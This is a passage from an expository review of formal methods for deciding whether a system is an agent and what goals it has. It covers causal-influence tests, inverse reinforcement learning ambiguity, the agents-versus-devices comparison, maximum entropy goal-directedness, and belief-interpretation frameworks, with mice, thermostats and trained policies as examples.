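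The extra nodes can also reveal aims that an ordinary graph leaves out. One proposal for safer content recommendation would reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that shifting those opinions would not increase its reward. But if developers fit the model to past users' clicks, a change in how people react to recommended content will change the predictions, and the recommender's policy will change with them. By Kenton and colleagues' criterion, the recommender can then be said to influence opinions in a goal-directed way. This may not be true if developers obtain the predictions another way, even though the ordinary graph is the same.

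### Two agents or one

In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor chooses an action. In Kenton and colleagues' one-step version, the action affects the state of the world, which determines the reward. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility is −(reward − prediction)², which is highest when that prediction is accurate.

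Suppose the reward is 1 in a good state and 0 otherwise, and the good state follows action A with probability 0.8 and action B with probability 0.3. A well-trained critic predicts 0.8 and 0.3, so the actor chooses A. If the experimenter changes the world so that A leads to the good state with probability 0.1, the critic lowers its prediction for A and the actor switches to B. But if the experimenter also holds the critic at its old predictions, the actor keeps choosing A. The critic therefore responds directly to the change in the world, while the actor responds to it only through the critic. The algorithm labels both as decisions with different utilities, so it finds two agents.

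The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano drew attention to another seemingly reasonable way to model the system, which treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of the machinery. A standard analysis of the resulting graph implies that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward, because neither lies on the path from the critic's decision to its utility. This is wrong, since the whole system picks whichever action brings more reward. The analysis misses this because the model doesn't treat the actor as an agent.

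A coarser graph that includes only the action, the state and the reward has one agent, which maximises reward. Kenton and colleagues considered this description accurate too, but did not prove it. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) proved it in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They count a coarse model as valid if it correctly predicts the simplified results of every intervention it can represent. In the example, both models predict A before the change and B after it, and the proof covers every change to how actions affect the state or how the state affects the reward. The same system can therefore be correctly described as having two agents at one level of detail and one agent at another.

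Two agents that want the same thing can't always be merged like this. In another example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 2 if they both choose 1, 1 if they both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. They can get stuck at 0 because neither gains by switching alone, whereas a single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. The one-agent model is therefore invalid. It becomes valid if each agent correctly assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, so whether the two can be modelled as one agent also depends on the kind of rationality the modeller assumes.

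Researchers can measure how closely a group resembles a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens voted on pollution levels, and modelled each country as one agent. They then changed the citizens' preferences. When countries used the median vote, the model's prediction error was 89% smaller than that of a baseline that assumed the changes had no effect. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the model's error was 9% larger than the baseline's.

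Zac Kenton, in the online discussion of Kenton and colleagues' paper, expected that coarse-graining could change the number of agents but not whether there were any. Jørgensen and colleagues prove roughly half of this. If none of the detailed mechanisms behind a coarse variable ever respond to other mechanisms, that variable can be an agent only in a trivial sense, provided the coarse model keeps all the detail in the variable's inputs.

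Without that proviso, a fixed rule can appear to change. Suppose a thermostat turns the boiler on below 20 °C, but an assessor records only whether the room is below 25 °C. If 90% of the readings below 25 °C are also below 20 °C in winter, but only 10% are in summer, the assessor will find the boiler on for 90% of those readings in winter and 10% in summer, even though the thermostat's rule is the same.

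### Rocks, thermostats and trained policies

| System | Change in consequences | Response | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock blocking a pipe | The pipe is wider | None | No |
| Thermostat | The heater cools the room | None | No |
| Thermostat and its designers | The heater cools the room | They build a different thermostat | Yes |
| Frozen policy | The cheese is usually on the left | None | Generally not |
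| Training process | The cheese is usually on the left | It produces a different policy | Yes |

The last two rows can give different results. Suppose training on the icy floor, with p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, produces the policy "go right". If someone then moves the cheese so that q = 0.1, the frozen policy's chance of getting it falls from 0.70 to 0.30, and retraining would bring it back to 0.70. The algorithm labels the cheese as the utility of the training process but finds no utility for the frozen policy. An assessor therefore cannot predict, just from what the training process optimises, that the deployed policy will look for cheese elsewhere.

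Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. In the online discussion, co-author Tom Everitt applied the same reasoning to a spinal reflex. He attributed the decision behind the reflex to evolution, because evolution in a different environment would have produced a different reflex. He contrasted such cases with "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

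The distinction may be a matter of degree. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, point out that a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve warmer fur over many generations. They suggest measuring how quickly and how effectively a system adapts, and to which changes. They also use Dennett's ranking of agents by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or, at the highest level, learning from others. They put language models at that level, partly because people can teach the models some things in a prompt.

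### Frozen weights and changing behaviour

The conclusion about frozen policies may not apply to a network whose input can include evidence about the consequences of its actions. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* describes a way to train language models to explore a task, reflect on the feedback and adapt their policy without changing their weights.

Suppose a frozen network chooses right when it learns that the ice usually carries it in the direction it chose, and left when it learns that the ice usually carries it the other way. Suppose it also responds to changes in where the cheese is, and stops responding when its choices have no effect. Its behaviour then matches the mouse's in every experiment. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the network seems to be an agent even though its weights never change, though they don't draw this conclusion themselves. A look-up table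 with the same responses would also be an agent, because the test depends only on how behaviour changes under intervention.

In line with this conclusion, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines the agent that training produces as a map from possible environment distributions to policies. "Go right" is only one policy in such a map. A network that switches to the best policy whenever it learns about a new environment implements at least part of the map itself.

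Someone could reply that the information about the ice is just another observation. The network's complete rule, which maps all its inputs to an action, never changes, so on this view the network hasn't adapted and isn't an agent. Both descriptions fit the same weights and behaviour. They differ in whether they treat the ice's slipperiness as changing the network's rule or only the input to a fixed rule.

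### Choices that remain

Kenton and colleagues state that "what is a decision or a utility node is frame-dependent", where the frame is the choice of variables. They illustrate this with a blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer's readings are correct. The thermometer gets a different label in each of three models. Abel and colleagues later used the claim about frame-dependence as a premise in arguing that agency always depends on a frame.

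| Variables in the model | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correctness of readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Decision | Neither | Utility |
| Thermometer and correctness | Not included | Decision | Utility |
| Blueprint and thermometer | Decision | Utility | Not included |

All three models are reasonable, since we can say that a designer chose the blueprint to get correct readings, that someone chose the thermometer for that purpose, or that the designer chose the blueprint to get the right thermometer. The choice of variables can also remove an agent from the model. MacDermott and colleagues describe a man who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that includes only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around the garden.

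*Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* argues that the mathematics of causal models gives no guidance on which variables to choose. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* proposes that a variable is well chosen if any given value of it has the same effect however the underlying details produce that value. Total cholesterol fails this test, because its effect depends on whether HDL or LDL has risen. All three thermometer models could pass, however, so the test narrows the choice of variables but doesn't settle it.

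The assessor must also decide which parts of a physical system are mechanisms and which are object-level variables, the variables that the mechanisms govern. In the online discussion of Kenton and colleagues, Ryan Carey wrote that the definition works well once this division is made, but that physical systems don't come already divided. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and how accurate an ant's beliefs about a coming battle must be before we can say that it fights to save its queen. Carey doubted that these questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than how to do it.

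Everitt replied that the division follows naturally when a situation repeats, as an appendix to the paper shows. In its example, a program repeatedly chooses between slot machines and receives a reward. Its rule for choosing in the second round depends on its choice and reward in the first, and that reward depends on the machines' payout rates. If we leave the first round's choice and reward out of the graph, an arrow runs directly from the payout rates to the program's new rule. Combining the matching mechanisms from the two rounds gives a mechanised graph in which the choice of machine is a decision and the reward is a utility. The assessor only has to specify the object-level variables in each round.

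But someone still has to decide what counts as a round, and that choice can determine whether a language model qualifies as an agent. Suppose a model that retains nothing from earlier conversations attempts the icy floor 50 times in one conversation and starts stepping the other way after a few slips. If each attempt is a round, its rule for choosing a move changes with the ice, so it can qualify. If each conversation is a round, it starts every round with the same rule for turning a history of slips into a move, so it never adapts.

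Roman Leventov, in a response to Kenton and colleagues, objected that agents capable of reflection, including humans, can change their policy after a single event. Any method that treats policies as fixed within a round will therefore misdescribe them. Everitt accepted that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment. He values the definition mainly because someone could in principle run the experiment, which makes informal arguments about agency more precise.

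The definition also requires the system to be aware of the change. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the mouse could learn about the ice through repeated trials and that an experimenter could tell a human. A system whose policy doesn't change may not care about the outcome, may be unable to adapt, or may not know about the change. A language model might also read a statement about new consequences and not believe it, so some researchers have tried to change models' beliefs through training instead.

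If almost anything counts as awareness, however, the test becomes too easy to pass. Suppose a thermostat has a switch for heating and cooling. If an experimenter makes the heater cool the room, they can flip the switch to match, and the thermostat will then turn the device on when the room is too warm instead of too cold. If the experimenter leaves the switch alone whenever the device is disconnected, the thermostat's response also disappears when its output has no effect. In a model that includes only the thermostat's output and the room's temperature, the thermostat passes the test and counts as an agent.

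One could object that the experimenter did the adapting by flipping the switch. This objection also applies to some extent to a network that changes direction because a prompt specifies which way to step, but much less to one that infers from its own slips that the ice has changed.

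## Goals as interpretations of behaviour

An experimenter who changes the consequences of a system's actions still has to interpret the response. Some researchers accept that attributing a goal always involves interpretation, and try to state the rules for interpreting behaviour so precisely that anyone who follows them gets the same answer. One group of methods requires an interpretation to predict behaviour well, while another requires the attributed beliefs, goals and actions to fit together over time.

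### Many rewards for one policy

A reward of zero everywhere fits every policy, and many less trivial rewards may also fit the observed policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this degeneracy and suggest choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as far as possible from worse ones. This excludes the zero reward, under which all policies are equally good, but they offer it only as a natural heuristic.

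More observations can remove some of the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a reward can be recovered up to a constant from behaviour in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, which set how quickly future rewards lose value. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best. However, their proof assumes that the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, so the observer must already know how the agent turns its reward into behaviour.

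*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It represents a person as a pair of a reward function R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with an observed policy if p(R) equals that policy.

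Suppose a mouse always walks straight to some cheese several steps away. At least five pairs are compatible with its policy.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picks the best route | Cheese is good |
| Picks the worst route | Cheese is bad |
| Ignores the reward and always walks to the cheese | Zero everywhere |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each step the mouse would take, 0 for any other |
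| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each step the mouse would take, 0 for any other |

Watching the mouse in more mazes would not distinguish between the first two rows. If −p is the planner that does with −R whatever p does with R, the pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) produce the same behaviour in every environment. Either pair can be used to predict the mouse, but the difference matters to someone who wants to help it, because one pair implies that the mouse wants cheese and the other that it wants to avoid cheese.

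A helper who knows nothing about the planner can't avoid this risk by being cautious. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem, which implies that for any policy the helper follows, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible. Suppose getting cheese is worth either 1 or −1 to the mouse, and not getting it is worth the opposite. The worst possible shortfall is 2. Tossing a coin to decide whether to provide cheese gives an expected value of 0, while the right choice would give 1, so the helper's shortfall is 1 whether or not the mouse wants cheese.

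### Why simplicity doesn't settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann argue in three steps that the obvious remedy, preferring the simplest compatible pair, doesn't help. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the pair.

1. Any compatible pair is enough to compute the policy, since a short program can run the planner on the reward. The policy therefore can't be much more complex than the simplest compatible pair.
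2. Another short program can turn the policy into any of the last three pairs in the table. For example, it can assign a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does. If the two programs together take 200 bits, these degenerate pairs are at most 200 bits longer than the simplest pair.
3. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also takes a short program, so (p, R) and (−p, −R) have nearly the same complexity.

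The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name and every other pair needs a very long description. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the basic conversions between pairs be short, which is a mild assumption for ordinary programming languages.

These steps show only that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any other. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that, for humans, the sensible pair is considerably more complex. They argue that a sensible account of a person's irrationality must include a lot of detail. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and change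 their minds about it. The conjecture is plausible for humans but less so for a system that plans well for a simple reward. The shortest description of that system's policy might be "run this planner on this reward", and then the sensible pair would be about as simple as the degenerate ones.

Even then, simplicity would not distinguish R from −R. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about each other's preferences must share "normative assumptions", which they cannot have learned from observation alone. Any method for inferring goals from behaviour therefore needs such assumptions, and the methods below differ in how they supply them.

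### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between Dennett's physical and intentional stances into a calculation. A "device" model describes a system directly as a rule from inputs to outputs. An "agent" model describes it as choosing actions to achieve a goal, with occasional mistakes. If both kinds of model are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

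P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [ P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device) ]

Each probability on the right is a weighted average over many models of that kind. The agent models cover a set of goals and every error rate ε from 0 to 1. For a given goal, the agent takes an optimal action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent models had only four possible goals, one for each balloon. In the device models, each move depended on the previous move and the kind of cell in front, which allows 4²⁴, or about 10¹⁴, deterministic rules. The table gives the negative log-probability of each path in nats, so a lower number means a better explanation.

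| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the direct path to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 nats gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−6.85) = 0.999 that the triangle is an agent. The triangle that changes course counts as an agent only because the researchers allowed agents to switch goals. Without that option, the agent models score 92.1 and the device models score better.

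The method gives the random path a 92% probability of coming from a device, but neither description fits the path well. A model that chose each of the four moves with probability 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than both. The 92% therefore means only that the device description fits less badly than the other one.

The method's result for the original mouse, which moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, depends on which models are compared. Suppose the mouse succeeds in four of five trials with the cheese on the left and four of five with the cheese on the right. A device model with a separate, unknown probability for each side gives this record a probability of 1/900. A model of an agent that wants cheese and has one unknown error rate gives it 1/495. The probability of an agent is then 900/(900 + 495) = 0.65, and it is the same for the noisy wire if the wire produces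 the same record. If the only device model is instead a faulty copier with one unknown error rate, it also gives the record a probability of 1/495, and the probability of an agent falls to 0.5.

The same calculation cannot determine whether the mouse seeks or avoids cheese. The error rate can be as high as 1, so the record fits a mouse that avoids cheese and errs in eight of ten trials exactly as well as one that seeks cheese and errs in two. This is less of a problem in the balloon experiment because the triangle has four moves, and a high error rate spreads probability over all the wrong ones.

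Orseau and colleagues consider replacing hand-picked lists with all computable models, weighted so that each additional bit of description halves a model's weight. But a device can then include a program that simulates agents, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that program. Penalising computing time as well weakens this equivalence, but if the penalty covers all of a device's calculations and leaves out an agent's planning, everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for the length of a goal, which is another choice for the assessor. They call the result a "subjective probability", and the paper's subtitle describes its definition of agency as relative.

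Kenton and colleagues' test for adaptation suggests two objections to this comparison. First, a program that had stored the route to the magenta balloon would produce the same path as one that had reaching the balloon as its goal, and would therefore get the same score of 11.3. Only a test such as moving the balloon or swapping the controls could distinguish them. Second, a system that doesn't adapt may still have a short goal-based description. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program. Its mechanical description is a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at go" is very short. Yet such a frozen policy generally fails Kenton and colleagues' test.

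### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure how well a system's behaviour can be predicted from a goal, instead of sorting systems into two classes. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), requires predictions for systems that pursue the goal imperfectly. For each level of expected utility the system could achieve, they therefore use the most random policy that achieves it. Choosing this policy requires no assumptions about the system beyond the goal and the level of success.

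When there is one decision, these policies have the form

π_β(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β E[U | d′, s])

where s is the observation, d the action, U the utility, and the sum runs over all available actions d′. The number β measures competence. At β = 0 the actions are random, and as β grows the best action becomes certain. MEG is the improvement over random guessing at the best value of β:

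MEG = max over β of the average of [ log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ]

where n is the number of actions and the average is over what the system really does. For a series of decisions, the improvements are added up, and the policies also take later rewards into account.

For the mouse, cheese has a utility of 1 and no cheese has a utility of −1. The predicted probability of moving towards the cheese is e^β/(e^β + e^−β). The prediction is best when this equals the mouse's actual rate of 0.8, which requires e^2β = 4, so β = ln 2. The mouse's score is again 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19 nats. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69 nats, the maximum with two actions.

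MEG counts only the regularity that the goal explains. Suppose another mouse always finds the cheese when it is on the left, but only 60% of the time when it is on the right. Its overall success rate is still 80%, so the best β remains ln 2 and its MEG remains 0.19 nats, or 0.278 bits. But the mutual information between cheese and move rises to 0.396 bits. Knowing that the mouse wants cheese doesn't help an observer predict its preference for the left.

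MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility function or adding a constant to it doesn't change MEG. This matters because the units of utility are arbitrary. If β were fixed at 1, the average log-probability for a mouse that always finds the cheese would be −0.13 with utilities of 1 and −1, but −0.018 with utilities of 2 and −2. MEG uses the best β instead, which halves when the utilities double, so the predictions stay the same.

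MEG is also provably zero for any utility that the system can't affect. All policies then achieve the same expected utility, so the most random policy chooses uniformly and predicts the system's actions no better than chance. The rock scores zero because it has only one available action and log 1 = 0.

### Opposite goals, means and ends

Rescaling includes multiplying by a negative number, so MEG gives a goal and its opposite the same score. A mouse that moves away from the cheese with probability 0.8 has a best β of −ln 2, and its score is 0.19, the same as that of the mouse that moves towards it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistently terrible results are as unlikely to be accidental as consistently good ones. They suggest making the score negative for any system that does worse than chance. This separates the two mice, but it assumes that a system is trying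 to get the result it keeps getting.

The frozen policy "go right" on the icy floor is uniquely best while the cheese is usually on the right, and it scores 0.69. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the policy becomes uniquely worst but, because of this symmetry, still scores 0.69. The sign correction changes the second score to −0.69, which shows that something has changed, but neither version of the score tests whether the system would adapt.

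MacDermott and colleagues also prove that MEG can't always separate means from ends. If a system's decisions affect a later target T only through some variables S, the system is at least as goal-directed towards S as towards T. So a system that steers towards an outcome next week must also appear to steer towards some state of the world tomorrow. An assessor can use this to detect a long-term goal without waiting for the outcome, but can't tell from this evidence which of the two the system ultimately wants. The theorem doesn't apply to the original mouse's position alone, because whether the mouse eats also depends on where the cheese is. The mouse ends up on each side half the time, so its MEG for being on the left is zero.

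An assessor who doesn't know the goal can search a set of utility functions and take the highest score. That score depends heavily on the choice of target variables. If the target is the policy's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because the assessor can assign a utility of 1 to exactly what the policy does and 0 to anything else. This utility function is essentially the degenerate reward in the fourth row of Armstrong and Mindermann's table. As β grows without limit, the model's prediction of every action approaches certainty, and the counter's score approaches its maximum of 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.08 nats per cycle.

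MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring goals over variables that exclude the system's actions, such as the states of its environment. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very insightful. They mention a penalty for complex utility functions as an alternative, but by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, such a penalty would probably need further assumptions about the planner.

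Excluding too much causes the opposite error, since a system can get a low score because it pursues something the assessor didn't think to include. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a high score as evidence of goal-directedness but don't treat a low score as evidence against it. Rajcic and Søgaard's doubts about specifying goals precisely also apply here.

### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step, wind also pushes it up one square with probability 0.3. The goal square gives a reward of 10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1. They calculated MEG once for this reward and once for the best utility function they could find using a small neural network.

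The first experiment tested policies that acted at random a fraction ε of the time, from 0.1 to 0.9. MEG for the environment's reward fell from 2.4 at ε = 0.1 to 0.20 at 0.5 and 0.008 at 0.9. MEG for the learned utility function fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and 0.091 at the same values of ε. The large gap between the two scores at ε = 0.1 may reflect the kind of mistakes these policies make. In the MEG model, a competent system makes serious errors less often than minor ones, but these policies are as likely to act at random near a cliff as in the open.

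In the second experiment, they extended the goal from one square to as many as four and measured the optimal policy for each version.

| Squares in the goal region | MEG, true reward | MEG, learned utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

As the goal region grew, the score for the true reward mostly fell, with a small rise at the end. An easier goal gives less evidence of deliberate pursuit because more policies achieve it. The score for the learned utility stayed high. The optimal policy headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the true reward did. The highest-scoring interpretation can therefore be narrower than the reward for which the policy is optimal. An assessor who relied on it might wrongly expect the system to ignore the other goal squares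 if the nearest ones were blocked.

In the first row, the learned function scores 34.3, below the true reward's 37.8. The best function of any form would score at least as high as the true reward, but the search can settle on a worse one, so it guarantees only a lower bound. The method also requires running different policies in the environment, and MacDermott and colleagues expect it to be intractable in many larger problems.

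MEG also depends on the situations a system encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first action could spend the rest of their time in different parts of the environment and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring MEG under interventions as well, which would bring it closer to Kenton and colleagues' test. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent only if the modeller has labelled certain variables as mechanisms, while MEG gives the same score with or without the labels.

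### Beliefs that update consistently

Another approach is to test whether the system's internal changes make sense as changes of belief. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assume that the assessor knows the system's internal states and how inputs change them. An interpretation map assigns each internal state a belief, in the form of a probability distribution over the hidden states of some environment.

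The map must satisfy one condition. If the system is in state m, takes action a and then moves to state m′ after input i, its belief in m′ must be the one that Bayes' rule requires:

belief(h′ | m′) = P(h′, i | belief in m, a) / P(i | belief in m, a)

Here h′ is the next hidden state, and the probabilities come from the environment model that the interpreter attributes to the system. If an input is impossible under this model, the condition does not constrain what the system does after receiving it.

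Suppose a hidden bit never changes and a sensor reports it wrongly with probability 0.2. A device keeps a tally n, adding 1 for each report of 1 and subtracting 1 for each report of 0. Starting from even odds, the probability that the bit is 1 should be 4ⁿ/(1 + 4ⁿ), which is 0.5, 0.8 and 0.941 for n = 0, 1 and 2. Each report multiplies or divides the odds by 4, as Bayes' rule requires, so this map from tallies to probabilities is consistent.

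A simpler device that stores only the latest report can't have these beliefs. A second report of 1 should raise its confidence from 0.8 to 0.941, but its physical state stays the same, so its dynamics rule out this interpretation. They allow another one, in which the device believes that someone tosses the bit again before every report. Its belief that the bit is 1 is then 0.8 after a report of 1 and 0.2 after a report of 0, regardless of earlier reports. This interpretation is permissible even if the real bit never changes, because Biehl and Virgo only require the beliefs to be consistent.

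Consistency doesn't determine the beliefs either. If the attributed model has an error rate of 0.1 instead of 0.2, each report changes the tally device's odds by a factor of 9, and the map 9ⁿ/(1 + 9ⁿ) is equally consistent. An interpreter could also say the device is certain the bit is 1 and dismisses every report of 0 as an error.

### Adding goals to beliefs

Biehl and Virgo add a decision problem to the interpretation because beliefs alone don't make an agent. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) specifies hidden states, actions, observations, the probabilities that connect them, and a reward for each action in each hidden state. Solving it means choosing, given the current belief, the action with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. They count a system as solving a POMDP if it has a consistent interpretation map and always takes the optimal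 action for the belief the map assigns. They define an agent as the system together with this interpretation. The rewards exist only in the interpretation, and the system never observes them.

They use a problem that the engineer Edward Sondik solved in 1978 to show that such systems exist. The system's state is a number m between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that the environment is in the first of two hidden states. The system takes one action if m is below 0.1188 and the other if m is higher. If m is 0.5 and the next input is 1, m becomes 0.648. Applying Bayes' rule to the attributed environment gives the same result: 0.45 × 0.9/(0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648.

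This definition requires exact Bayesian updating, so it excludes networks that only approximate it. But it doesn't exclude the look-up table. The table keeps the whole history, and if the history determines the network's internal state, an interpreter can assign to each history the belief that the network would have. The table then matches the network in both beliefs and actions. Looking at internal states therefore doesn't distinguish computed answers from stored ones here, because the definition doesn't limit how much computation the interpretation map can perform.

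### A good regulator can be given a model

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, use a simpler kind of belief, a set of states the environment might be in, to show how common such interpretations are. The interpreter chooses a "good set" of combined states of system and environment to represent the goal. The system is a good regulator if the good set has a non-empty subset that the combined state never leaves once it is there.

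Every good regulator can provably be interpreted as having beliefs about its environment, updating them consistently and always believing that its goal is satisfied. To find what the system believes in a given internal state, the interpreter uses a closed set of combined system and environment states, and lists every environment state that can occur with that internal state in the set. Because the combined state never leaves the set, the updated list always includes the environment's true next state. Conversely, any system that can be interpreted this way is a good regulator.

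Even a simple thermostat leaves the interpreter with several choices. Suppose the temperature rises by 1 °C per step with the boiler on and falls by 1 °C with it off. After each step, the thermostat turns the boiler on if the room is below 20 °C and off otherwise. Even once the interpreter decides that the goal is to keep the room between 18 and 21 °C, at least three closed parts of that range support attributing different beliefs to the thermostat.

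| Closed part | Belief when the boiler is on | Belief when the boiler is off |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 19 °C | 20 °C |
| Intermediate | 18 or 19 °C | 20 or 21 °C |
| Largest | 18, 19 or 20 °C | 19, 20 or 21 °C |

All three sets of beliefs are consistent with the same device, room and goal. If the interpreter can also choose any goal, every system qualifies as goal-directed, because every system keeps its combined state within the set of all possible states.

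Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop to illustrate trivial interpretations. It has only one internal state, so its belief never changes, whatever the door does. The same is true of the rock in the pipe. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change in complicated ways as clues come in. Virgo and colleagues expect many systems to fall between the two, but they don't yet have a measure of how trivial an interpretation is.

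They conclude that an observer has to choose the system's boundary, its goal, and how to interpret the system as pursuing that goal. They also suggest ways to reduce this dependence on the observer, such as studying every possible set of choices at once, ranking the choices numerically, or taking the system's continued existence as the goal.

### Environments that include a goal

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider only a system's policy, not its internal states. They combine the attributed beliefs and goal in a teleo-environment, an imagined environment that responds to each action with an observation and a hidden signal of success or no success. The attributed goal is to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once. An interpretation is permissible if the system's policy is optimal in the imagined environment, which need not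 resemble the real one.

Every system has at least one such interpretation, because any policy is optimal in an environment where actions make no difference. McGregor and colleagues also prove that a policy is uniquely optimal in some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic. The counter, for example, is uniquely optimal in an environment where each correct output has a 50% chance of bringing success and one wrong output makes success impossible from then on. The counter eventually succeeds with probability 1, and any mistake lowers that probability. A system that makes its first mistake on the fourth output succeeds with probability 1 − (½)³ = 7/8.

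A random policy can't be uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies, and if the mixture is optimal, each of those policies must be optimal too.

| Case | An environment in which its policy is optimal | Can it be uniquely optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Any, because it has only one action | Yes, trivially |
| Counter | One wrong output ends all chance of success | Yes |
| Thermostat | One departure from its switching rule ends all chance of success | Yes |
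| Mouse and noisy wire | Both moves are equally likely to succeed | No |
| Network or table that always takes its most probable action | One departure from its policy ends all chance of success | Yes |
| Network or table that gives every action some probability | No single action affects the chance of success | No |

The mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. In an environment that favoured the cheese, the other 20% of its moves would be suboptimal, so the mouse must be indifferent between the two sides under every permissible interpretation. The same applies to any network that samples its actions and gives every action a nonzero probability. MEG handles these cases better because it allows for mistakes. In the teleo-environment framework, whether a network can have a more informative interpretation may depend on whether the assessor includes the sampler within the network's boundary.

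McGregor and colleagues conclude that agents can't be identified by distinctive behaviour, because every deterministic system behaves exactly like an ideal agent with some beliefs and some goal. They describe this as a challenge for approaches such as Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices, which has to assume from the start that some goals are more plausible than others. McGregor and colleagues' own framework doesn't yet rank interpretations.

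### Beliefs that depend on the goal

The framework also produces an unusual rule for updating beliefs. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, a system's first step succeeds with probability 0.9. The system enters environment X if the step succeeds and environment Y if it fails, but it can't detect which has happened. Action A succeeds in X, and action B succeeds in Y.

B is the better choice even though ordinary Bayesian updating gives X a probability of 0.9, because a system in X has already succeeded and gains nothing from succeeding again. Choosing A gives a total success probability of 0.9, whereas choosing B gives 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The best system therefore acts as if it were certain to be in Y. McGregor and colleagues call this rule value-laden filtering, in which the system updates on its observations and on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded.

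An observer who saw the system choose B could conclude that it falsely believes it is in Y. Another could conclude that it knows it is probably in X but doesn't care about succeeding twice. McGregor and colleagues prove that an interpretation of the second kind, with ordinary Bayesian updating, also always exists. The two observers attribute different beliefs and goals to the system, but both predict every action correctly.

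McGregor and colleagues suspect that limits on a system's memory or reasoning could help show which attributions are useful. Such limits can also make randomness optimal. Suppose a driver passes two identical exits, must leave by the second, and can't remember whether the first has gone by. A driver who always exits leaves too early, and one who never exits misses the turn. A driver who exits with probability ½ each time succeeds with probability ½ × ½ = ¼, the best possible without memory. McGregor and colleagues show that in a version of this problem, known as the absent-minded driver, the optimal policy can't be given beliefs that update by value-laden filtering.

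## The argument that agency always depends on a frame

Two observers can predict everything a system does and still attribute different beliefs and goals to it. Abel and colleagues argue that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame, a set of commitments that someone has to make before measuring, and that the choice of frame is arbitrary. They therefore don't expect better methods to remove this kind of disagreement.

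### Four premises and a conjunction

Abel and colleagues claim that each of the four conditions for agency needs its own commitment, though they don't make every claim equally general.

| Condition | What someone has to choose | Where the claim applies |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | A boundary | Nearly all agents |
| Source of action | A set of causal variables | Some cases |
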